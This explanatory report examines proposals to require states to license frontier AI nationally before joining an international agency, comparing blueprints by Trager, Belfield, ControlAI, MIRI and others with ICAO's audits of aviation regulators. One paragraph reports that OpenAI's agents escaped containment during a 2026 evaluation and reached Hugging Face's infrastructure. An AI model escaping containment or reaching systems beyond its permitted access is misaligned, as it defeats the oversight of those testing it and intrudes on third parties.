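# Requiring States to License and Oversee Frontier AI Nationally Before They Join an International Agency

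## What the entry condition asks of a state

Researchers and governments have proposed several versions of an international agency for artificial intelligence, none of which exists as of December 2026. Some of these proposals include an entry condition, under which a state could join only if it already regulates AI developers on its territory to a standard that the agency sets. The state would need a national authority, a public body that licenses the development of the most capable AI models, inspects the firms and data centres involved, and penalises those that break the rules. The agency would examine that authority before admitting the state, and would not accept a promise to meet the condition later.

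### What the national authority would license

The entry condition applies to frontier AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines these as highly capable foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) whose dangerous capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security. Its examples of such capabilities include designing chemical weapons and evading human control.

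As a legal trigger this definition has a drawback. A licence has to come before the activity it permits, and nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it exists. Drafters therefore tend to reach for something that a developer can state in advance, namely the size of the training run. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. It typically occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers count its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common approximation for the total is

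FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A run with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can reach the same figure from the other side: if 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they need about 35 days to get there. A developer that declares a run of half that size, while the data centre's records show 10,000 chips busy for 35 days, has some explaining to do.

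A compute threshold is the number of FLOP (or of chips) above which a rule applies. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the run in the example needs a licence. That number will soon be outdated, however. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that the fall comes from better algorithms and not just from cheaper chips, a developer could later train an equally capable model with far fewer FLOP, so the agency would have to keep revising the threshold.

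### Licence, notification and voluntary test

Licensing and notification differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. Under a licensing law, the developer has to wait, because the run is illegal until the authority approves it. Under a notification law, the developer can start once it has filed its papers, and the authority needs a separate power, and the will to use it, to stop the run. A voluntary test gives the authority even less control, since the developer may decline the test, or take it and go ahead whatever the result.

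A law can be binding even if it only requires firms to notify a regulator. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* covers a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who found a voluntary federal process in the United States under Executive Order 14409 and binding duties in California and the European Union. Fusco does not recommend licensing. He recommends that developers notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and restrict access. These duties would apply only to models that combine serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure, which keeps the burden off small developers and security researchers. A state that adopted only his scheme would fail an entry condition that required licences.

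The timing of the check also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Biometric Update points out, this and the similar incidents of 2026 occurred in testing, before the systems reached customers. A licence that a developer needs only for release would have come too late. This is a fair argument for licensing the training run, although such a licence would have helped only if its terms had also covered containment during tests.

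### Two layers of oversight

The entry condition assumes that firms deal with their national authority and the authority deals with the agency. A developer applies at home for permission to start a run. The authority compares the plan with the agency's standards, grants or refuses the licence, visits the data centre and imposes fines for violations. From time to time the agency's auditors visit the authority. They read its statute, ask about its staff and budget, and check its files to see how often it has refused a licence or punished anyone. This oversight audit is of the regulator, and the auditors can do most of it without examining a model. Civil aviation works roughly this way, with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) auditing the national regulators that oversee airlines.

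An agency could instead inspect the firms itself, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear facilities. Politicians seem to prefer this comparison. Anews reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened the institution he has in mind to the IAEA. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, pointed to the IAEA as a model for verification. Ho and colleagues name the IAEA among the precedents for a single "Advanced AI Governance Organization", along with the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. They leave open whether the organisation would monitor compliance.

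The entry condition matters more when the agency has no inspectors of its own. An agency with inspectors could admit a state that has hardly any regulator, because it would inspect the firms itself. But if the agency knows the firms only through the national regulator, and that regulator is weak, it can't tell what they are doing. This is the basic case for checking the regulator before admitting the state.

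### Condition, duty and certificate

Proposals often fail to distinguish three arrangements that have different legal effects. Ho and colleagues, for instance, list issuing "certifications / licenses" among the ways to monitor compliance, which could apply to a firm or a state, and to a member or a non-member. Varland, an imaginary state used here to illustrate the differences, has one frontier developer, two large data centres, and a law requiring developers to notify a ministry before a big training run.

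Suppose the agency's treaty contains an entry condition and Varland applies to join. The agency's examiners read Varland's law and find that the ministry has no power to refuse a training run. Varland must stay outside until its parliament has passed a licensing act and the new authority has the staff and money to apply it. In the meantime, Varland has no vote on the standards, and the agency has no right under the treaty to audit it or hold it to any obligation.

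Suppose instead that licensing is a duty of membership. Varland signs, becomes a member at once, and has, say, two years to set up its authority. If it has done nothing by then, it is in breach of the treaty but still a member. The agency can no longer withhold membership, which was its simplest form of pressure, and can respond only with the sanctions that the treaty provides, perhaps publicity or a loss of voting rights.

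A state can hold a certificate without joining the agency. Varland, for example, could ask the agency to examine its system, and the agency could find that the law and its enforcement meet the standard. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, and his co-authors call such a finding jurisdictional certification. Its value depends on what other states make conditional on it. They might let Varland's firms buy advanced chips from them, or offer AI services in their markets, only while the certificate is valid. A member that let its regulatory authority weaken could lose the certificate and still remain a member.

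A treaty can combine these, and a drafter who wants licensing to last will probably have to, because the entry condition alone applies only once, at admission. The day after joining, Varland could halve its authority's budget without violating the condition, unless the treaty also imposed a continuing duty or required the certificate to be renewed.

### Reasons for the condition, and worries about it

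The entry condition is mainly meant to leave developers no safe haven from regulation. If Varland licenses large training runs and its neighbour does not, a developer can train a model there and offer it in Varland over the internet. Ho and colleagues argue more generally that national regulation may be ineffective even inside the state that adopts it, because AI can be accessed and cause harm across borders.

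Secrecy is another reason for national oversight. A developer's most valuable possession is its model's weights, the parameter values that anyone could use to copy the model. A firm or government that would never show these to foreign inspectors might show them to its own regulator.

National authorities can also act fast. On 12 June 2026, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. An international body seems unlikely to get that result with a letter. Such speed has drawbacks, though, because the order left people asking what evidence supported it and who could review it.

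The most immediate worry is that a strict condition would shut many states out of the body that writes the rules, because they have neither a frontier developer nor the staff to regulate one. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, objects that such countries already use AI in government services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies build or release it.

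A state can also comply only on paper, by passing a model statute and opening an office that never refuses a licence, and an auditor who reads only the statute will not notice this.

The remaining worry is sovereignty, since the condition lets foreign officials judge a parliament's legislation. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke there against new structures of global governance. Leaving licences and penalties to national governments weakens this objection but does not remove it.

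### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The most prominent request for an agency is a joint appeal that Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched at the UN on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

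Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France as absent, and notes that the appeal is not binding and does not create an agency. The absence of the United States and China matters most because most frontier developers are based there.

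The signatories set no entry terms and do not mention licences, national licensing authorities or who could join the institution. Their trigger, a capability threshold, is also poorly suited to licensing training runs, because evaluators can confirm a capability only once there is a model to test. Some critics think this route is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could already hold developers to account under existing law. That is a reason not to wait for an agency, but hardly an objection to the entry condition, which would require states to do at home much of what he wants.

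Singapore went further on 26 September, when Balakrishnan proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Framework conventions are usually open to every state and begin with general obligations, to which the parties add detail later. If this one did the same, any licensing requirement would be a duty of membership rather than a condition of joining. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. Nobody has settled whether countries would recognise each other's evaluations, or whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

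A letter from scientists followed in October 2026, again without setting entry terms, and on 9 November President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a separate declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, and all but France had already joined the September appeal. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The parties did not agree on shared risk limits or on rules for admitting states to any international body.

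Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Goldberg explained beforehand, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the organisers did not intend to negotiate rules there. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless asked states at the summit for a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also said that national approaches need not follow one model (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). A strict entry condition would fit poorly with both remarks.

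The General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. That month it also takes up a Russian resolution that calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The resolution passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The count suggests that many governments might resist an agency that reserved its benefits for states with expensive regulators, though the vote was about access, not licensing. The next large UN meeting on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is in May 2027, and the year that Guterres gave member states ends that November.

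## What the published blueprints require

The leaders who signed the September appeal left the terms of any new institution open, but researchers and campaigners have been drafting terms since 2023. Their blueprints differ on how much a state's regulator must be able to do, and on whether the state needs that regulator before it receives any benefit from the scheme.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the blueprint closest to the entry condition. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would examine states and leave governments to oversee their own firms. The IAIO would draw up standards with national regulators, then certify that a state has adopted them in its law and can enforce them reliably.

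The second count is meant to catch a state that passes a model statute but never refuses a licence. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to check whether a regulatory system achieves a defined set of outcomes. They point to the Financial Action Task Force, whose assessors look for 11 "immediate outcomes" in a country's work against money laundering and terrorist financing. Varland, the imaginary state with one frontier developer, would fail on capacity if its authority had no inspectors, even with the right statute.

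Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system but do not insist on it; the standards could instead let each government choose its own mechanism. Under licensing, a state would license frontier models above a compute threshold of, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 chips. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip used earlier, 1,000 chips need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a data centre below the chip limit could not quickly train a model above the compute limit. A treaty that let governments choose their mechanism would still have to say which alternatives to licensing qualify.

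The proposal covers only civilian AI, not AI that a government develops under its own control for its armed forces, intelligence services or other sensitive work. Varland could therefore hold a valid certificate while its army, without a licence, trained a larger model than any its firms had built.

The IAIO would not need treaty powers. Its certificates would take effect through national laws that make access to a state's markets and chips conditional on certification. Trager and colleagues note that ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe were both created without a treaty. The IAIO could be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership.

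If there is no treaty, there may be no membership to refuse, and an unregulated state would miss out on trade instead. Trager and colleagues also want states without frontier developers to sit on the IAIO's board, and they do not tie those seats to certification. Varland could therefore help write standards that it does not yet meet, which partly answers the complaint that a strict condition would silence the countries with the weakest regulators.

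The blueprints presumed that the leading AI states would build their own regulators. They predicted that licensing "or a close substitute" would probably emerge in the coming years, along with liability for harm. In the United States, however, the federal process was still voluntary in 2026.

### Why the agency stays out of the laboratories

Trager and colleagues leave oversight of the firms to national regulators mainly to protect the firms' secrets. An inspector judging whether a frontier model is safe would probably need to see how the developer made it, including the algorithms, data preparation and training settings. The inspector could take that knowledge back to their own country, or a hacker could copy it from the agency's files. Scholars believe some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear technology in this way. A national authority can serve as a "firewall" by seeing the firm's secrets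 and passing on only what the agency needs to judge the authority itself.

National authorities can also act faster than an international agency. The IAEA can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the response is slow and political. AI inspections would also have to cover different states from nuclear ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), IAEA inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but the AI developers that most need watching are in the leading states. Those states are rivals and would be admitting each other's nationals to their laboratories.

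Secrets can still leak through the standards. If a firm finds a way to reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold should also fall to a tenth, but a government that asks the agency to lower it reveals to rivals that such a method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could treat such information as the IAEA treats national intelligence, with non-disclosure agreements and access for only a few staff. It could also adopt a threshold that a state recommends without hearing the reasons, although other states would find that less persuasive. Trager and colleagues concede that these procedures will probably not solve the problem entirely.

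The firewall also limits what the IAIO can find out. If Varland's authority has grown too close to its one developer, its files will appear to be in order, and the IAIO's examiners will have little else to check. Trager and colleagues mention one remedy, an international register of AI chips' owners and locations. The examiners could compare it with the authority's list of licensed data centres and ask about any differences. The IAIO would monitor firms itself mainly in states that lacked the means to do so and asked for its help.

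### Turning the free-rider problem round

Each state benefits when others close their markets to a permissive, uncertified state, but would rather keep buying that state's cheap AI services itself. This free-rider problem is a common reason why states fail to enforce their agreements.

Trager and colleagues suggest an optional measure to address the difficulty of getting states to act together against a violator. To be certified, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, after some lead time. If it kept trading with uncertified countries, it would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore be the default, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly state would have to persuade the others to change the international rules. The difficulty of collective action would then help keep the restrictions in place.

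A simple calculation shows how this is supposed to work. Let *c* be what Varland loses each year by refusing AI products from an uncertified neighbour, *V* the annual value of its own AI trade with certified states, and *p* the chance that the IAIO withdraws Varland's certificate if it does not refuse them. Without the rule, Varland pays *c* and gets little in return. With the rule, it does better to enforce whenever

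*c* < *p* × *V*.

If the neighbour's products are worth $200 million a year to Varland and the certified markets are worth $5 billion, any chance above 4 per cent is enough.

Both terms on the right can shrink, however. *V* depends on who else holds a certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure might set off a cascade that leaves a weaker agreement with optional enforcement, or no agreement at all. When a state with a large market leaves, *V* falls for all those that remain, until enforcement is no longer worthwhile for some of them.

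The value of *p* depends on how willing the agency is to decertify a powerful state. If the United States were the state that failed to enforce, the IAIO would have to withdraw the certificate of one of the largest markets, and every other certified state would then have to restrict its AI trade with the United States or lose its own certificate. Few governments would welcome that. So part of the free-rider problem reappears inside the agency when it makes this decision. Trager and colleagues claim only that their rule reverses the usual logic "to some extent".

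They also accept that founding states would need more political will to launch this version than one that only asked them to enforce. They support it by citing a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects, and they say a similar requirement has worked in parts of maritime regulation. This evidence is indirect because it comes from other fields.

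### Advanced chips as the reward

Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, draws a similar condition from nuclear precedents in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). His proposal starts with national regimes, which an International AI Agency (IAIA) would harmonise and monitor. To back this up, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the IAIA had certified its regime for frontier AI.

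The national regimes would grow in stages. At first, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run. Belfield set the threshold for such a run at 10²⁶ FLOP and expected it to rise. Later, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment, and "in time" they might need the regulator's approval before starting the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Rules on security, audits of data centres and permission to release a model would develop alongside these requirements.

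Only prior approval amounts to licensing a training run, and Belfield presents it as a possible end point. In the early years, a state that required only notification might therefore receive a certificate. A drafter who borrows his plan has to decide which stage a state must have reached, or the condition will require much less than its wording suggests.

A government could pressure a firm to accept oversight by keeping it from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier training run, and members of the international agreement could do the same to a state. Belfield argues that the chip supply is easier to control than the supply of nuclear goods because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing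 power in a few places, and says the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Cutting off new chips would also take longer to affect a state that has already stockpiled them.

The IAIA would examine firms more directly than Trager's organisation would, since Belfield's later stages for it include trials of data-centre audits and inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore groups his chip agreement with treaties whose verification body can inspect across all signatory states. It distinguishes such a body from a domestic regulator, which has legal authority over firms at home but limited reach abroad. Belfield seems to want the agency to check the regulator and, eventually, to verify some of the facts itself. That would make the certificate more reliable but give up some of the secrecy that Trager and colleagues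 were trying to preserve.

### Regulators with no agency above them

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments from the campaign group ControlAI, describes a licensing authority in detail but includes no international examiner. ControlAI also published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer strategy by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors. In the brief, ControlAI proposes turning the AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study and test advanced models, into independent regulators with the power to license.

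A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone who builds on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic if the model's abilities did not grow significantly.

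Some AI systems would be illegal at any size, including those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and those that develop or improve other AI. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

The figure for data centres is low, equivalent to roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At realistic speeds, that many chips would take about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute licence covers many operators that could never host a licensable run on their own. This may help to catch a developer that spreads its run over several sites, but it also gives the authority far more licensees to supervise than Trager's figure of 1,000 chips would. A small state that copied the brief would spend much of its oversight budget supervising these operators.

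ControlAI's brief sets no terms for admitting states to an international body, and under its plan no outside body would check whether the regulators do their job. It can still serve as a model for the national authority that an entry condition requires, but it gives the agency's examiners no way to recognise a bad one.

### A power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would set a compute threshold above which development requires rigorous oversight. The treaty would mandate audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

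A power to pause is weaker than a power to license when the authority cannot tell whether a run is safe. A licensing authority can withhold permission until the developer produces better evidence, whereas an institute that can only pause must let the run continue until it concludes that the risk is unacceptable. The review of earlier proposals by Scholefield and colleagues records a disagreement about whether the evidence should have to show danger or safety. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, and recommends tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to create a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

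The choice matters because of the current limits of testing. Scholefield and colleagues point out that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If most results are ambiguous, a licensing authority will tend to stop runs, while a pausing authority will tend to let them go ahead. An agency whose standard could be met by either arrangement would be accepting quite different levels of caution.

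It is also less clear who would oversee the institutes themselves. They are mostly national bodies, so a network of them resembles peer supervision, in which each government relies on the others' institutes to be competent and honest. The treaty's summary presents the audits as obligations that the treaty itself would create, so a state would not have to pass them before signing.

Several other proposals in the review would leave national authorities with less to license. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibits those above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would assign runs above 10²⁴ FLOP to a multinational consortium. Under either plan, a national regulator would supervise only smaller models, so the agency would learn little about the most dangerous work by examining that regulator.

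### Treaties that ban the largest runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further still. They believe nobody can yet make AI safe once it far exceeds human abilities, so they see no point in licensing attempts to build it. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would begin to require a licence. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. States could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

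Each party would have to create or empower a domestic agency, mainly to police research. The agreement restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. The domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise those who break the restrictions, and provide a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. It would not decide whether to approve medium-sized training runs, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. This is nearly the opposite of Trager's division of labour, in which the domestic authority controls training and the international body is not involved.

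Two versions of the text differ on who approves those training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires a party to report the planned run to an International Superintelligence Agency, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run may start if the agency has not replied after 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. The party can appeal against excessive delay.

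Scher and colleagues removed this default from their paper. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors may refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The paper appears to be the later version, because one passage still mentions the International Superintelligence Agency, which its articles have replaced with a "Coalition Technical Body". Judged by what happens when the authority does nothing, the website's draft falls between notification and licensing, while the paper requires a licence from two foreign governments.

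The website's draft and the paper would affect a smaller state very differently. In the website's draft, every party has a vote in the agency's conference, and the agency keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. In the paper, the United States and China are at first the only members of the executive council. Each has a veto, and both receive everything the technical body learns. Varland's developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors from both countries, and Varland's own regulator could not overrule them.

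Neither text requires a state to have a domestic agency before it joins. The obligation to have one applies to "each Party", meaning states that have already joined. The article that creates this obligation sets no deadline, although another article gives parties 120 days to inventory their larger groups of chips and move them to declared facilities. The website's draft has no article on admission, but a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable those chips.

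The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues does not make competent national regulation a condition of joining, because a halt meant to last decades needs every country that could host a large training run, including those with poor regulators. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. A state turned away for having a weak authority would be free to do what the treaty forbids. The treaty therefore admits such states, denies AI chips to those that stay outside, and relies on international inspectors where the national authority falls short. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a weak regulator can safely be left waiting for its certificate only to the extent that the trade restrictions prevent risky training in the meantime.

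### Entry conditions and duties side by side

Of these texts, Trager's and Belfield's contain a true entry condition, because the agency must approve the national regime before the state receives the benefit. That benefit is access to a market, for AI products and chips in Trager's plan and for advanced chips in Belfield's. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the two MIRI-linked drafts impose duties on states once they are parties. ControlAI asks governments to set up regulators but provides for no international body for states to join. A drafter who wants to make *membership* depend on a working regulator can use the examination of national regimes from Trager and colleagues, but these blueprints contain no model for the admission clause.

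The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI offers no model either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in that study had negotiated or signed it, but doing so had not placed any of them under an obligation aimed at general-purpose models. South Africa, whose president signed the September appeal, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and had no domestic provisions within the study's scope.

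The blueprints differ as much in their thresholds as in their institutions. The run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier example would need a licence under Trager's suggested threshold and under ControlAI's. It would fall below Belfield's threshold, and the MIRI-linked drafts would make it illegal.

| Blueprint | Domestic body and powers | Threshold | Before or after joining | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
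| Trager and colleagues | Regulator able to enforce the standards; licensing is the suggested method | 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 chips, as examples | Before certification (entry condition for trade) | The IAIO examines the state's law and capacity |
| Belfield | Regulator that starts with notification and may later approve runs | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Before chip imports (entry condition for chips) | The IAIA certifies and monitors the regime |
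| ControlAI | Independent regulator with three licences and power to delete systems | 10²⁵ FLOP for training; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for data centres | Neither; there is nothing to join | No international body |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes that oversee audits and can pause development | A compute threshold | Duty under the treaty | The network of institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | Agency that polices restricted research | Approval from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Duty of each party | US and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body |
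| If Anyone Builds It | Agency that polices restricted research | Report from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Duty of each party | The International Superintelligence Agency |

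## How aviation audits national regulators

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed IAIO partly on ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. By the start of 2025 ICAO had audited regulators in 187 of its 193 member states, which provides a good deal of evidence about how such audits work. But ICAO has never required states to pass an audit before joining, so its audits provide no evidence about how an entry condition works.

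### What states agreed in Chicago

International airlines could hardly operate if every country they flew to retested their aircraft and pilots. Governments dealt with this in a treaty they signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) gives the text with its amendments.

Article 33 obliges each state to accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences of the state where an aircraft is registered, as long as that state's requirements are at least as strict as the treaty's minimum standards. Under Article 37, states agree to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts the standards, which now fill 19 annexes. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable if it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference, which ICAO then reports to the other states.

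An AI treaty that copied Article 38 would let the imaginary Varland opt out of a standard easily. If the standard required a licence for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, Varland could notify the agency that it licenses only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, without breaking any rule. Other states would at least know about the gap, and a clause like Article 33 would let them refuse to recognise Varland's licences.

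Article 33 also covers only a state's written requirements, so a state can satisfy it by copying good regulations that its inspectors never apply. ICAO had no compulsory programme for detecting this until 1999, 52 years after the convention came into force. It started the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in response to a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s.

### What the auditors look for

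ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, divides a regulator's work into eight "critical elements". It compares the average score for each element in 2014 and 2024, using data from 159 states.

| Critical element | What a state must have or do | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to firms and their records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
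| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed rules that match the treaty's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with enough staff and money, and guidance on conflicts of interest | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications, training and training records | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety-critical information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
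| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks that applicants meet the requirements before they start | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned, continuing inspection of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of known problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Elements 1 to 5 cover what a state sets up, and elements 6 to 8 cover what it then does. The average score for the first five rose by 9.6 points in ten years, but the average for the other three rose by less than 4. Resolving safety issues had the lowest score in 2024 and had improved by only two points. Governments seem to find it easier to write rules and train inspectors than to get known problems fixed. An examiner of AI regulators should probably expect the same pattern.

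ICAO's auditors assess the elements through protocol questions. Each question tests one element in one of eight areas, such as aircraft operations, air navigation or airports. The 2020 edition has 790 questions. Auditors leave out any that do not apply to a country, such as questions about aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft.

ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by risk, considering their earlier results, air traffic and progress on known problems. The state first supplies information about its aviation sector, which ICAO uses to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. A full audit usually takes about two weeks. The auditors assess the regulator and, as ICAO stresses in its guide to the programme, do not inspect airlines or airports. They ask for evidence, and if the regulator cannot produce enough, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory".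 The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator, much as Miotti and Wasil want to place it on AI developers.

The state must then submit a corrective action plan. ICAO (2026) describes the remaining steps in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific. The state carries out the plan, reassesses itself against the relevant questions and uploads its evidence. ICAO staff in Montreal can check a new statute or manual without travelling, but they usually need to visit the country on a "validation mission" to confirm that inspectors are following it. The state's score rises only when ICAO accepts the evidence.

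The process is slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 2,862 new findings in 2025 and 985 closed, or almost three new findings for each one closed. ICAO completed 15 audits that year, some limited to a single area. At that rate it would need about 13 years to visit every member. States can also ask for a delay. Bahrain postponed an audit from December 2025 to the following summer, then postponed it again.

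Some problems are too urgent for this timetable. ICAO declares a Significant Safety Concern when a state lets an airline, airport or other permit holder keep operating below the minimum requirements and the risk to international aviation is immediate. The declaration is a judgement on the regulator and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. According to ICAO's *USOAP Results*, a public website for comparing countries' scores, ICAO sends the detailed findings to all member states so that they can decide what to do. Such declarations are rare. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new concern that year.

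### Working out Thailand's score

ICAO calls its score "effective implementation", or EI, and calculates it as

EI = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

Its auditors visited Thailand from 27 August to 8 September 2025 and gave its regulator 84.62 per cent for the oversight of airports. ICAO's regional paper gives only the percentage, but the sum behind it is easy to reconstruct. The 2020 edition has 143 questions on airports, and 121 satisfactory answers produce exactly this score:

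121 ÷ 143 × 100 = 84.62.

If 13 of the questions did not apply to Thailand, 110 satisfactory answers out of 130 would produce the same figure. Assuming all 143 applied, Thailand had 22 unsatisfactory answers left, and correcting each one would add 0.7 points. ICAO calculates a country's overall score in the same way from the questions in all eight areas.

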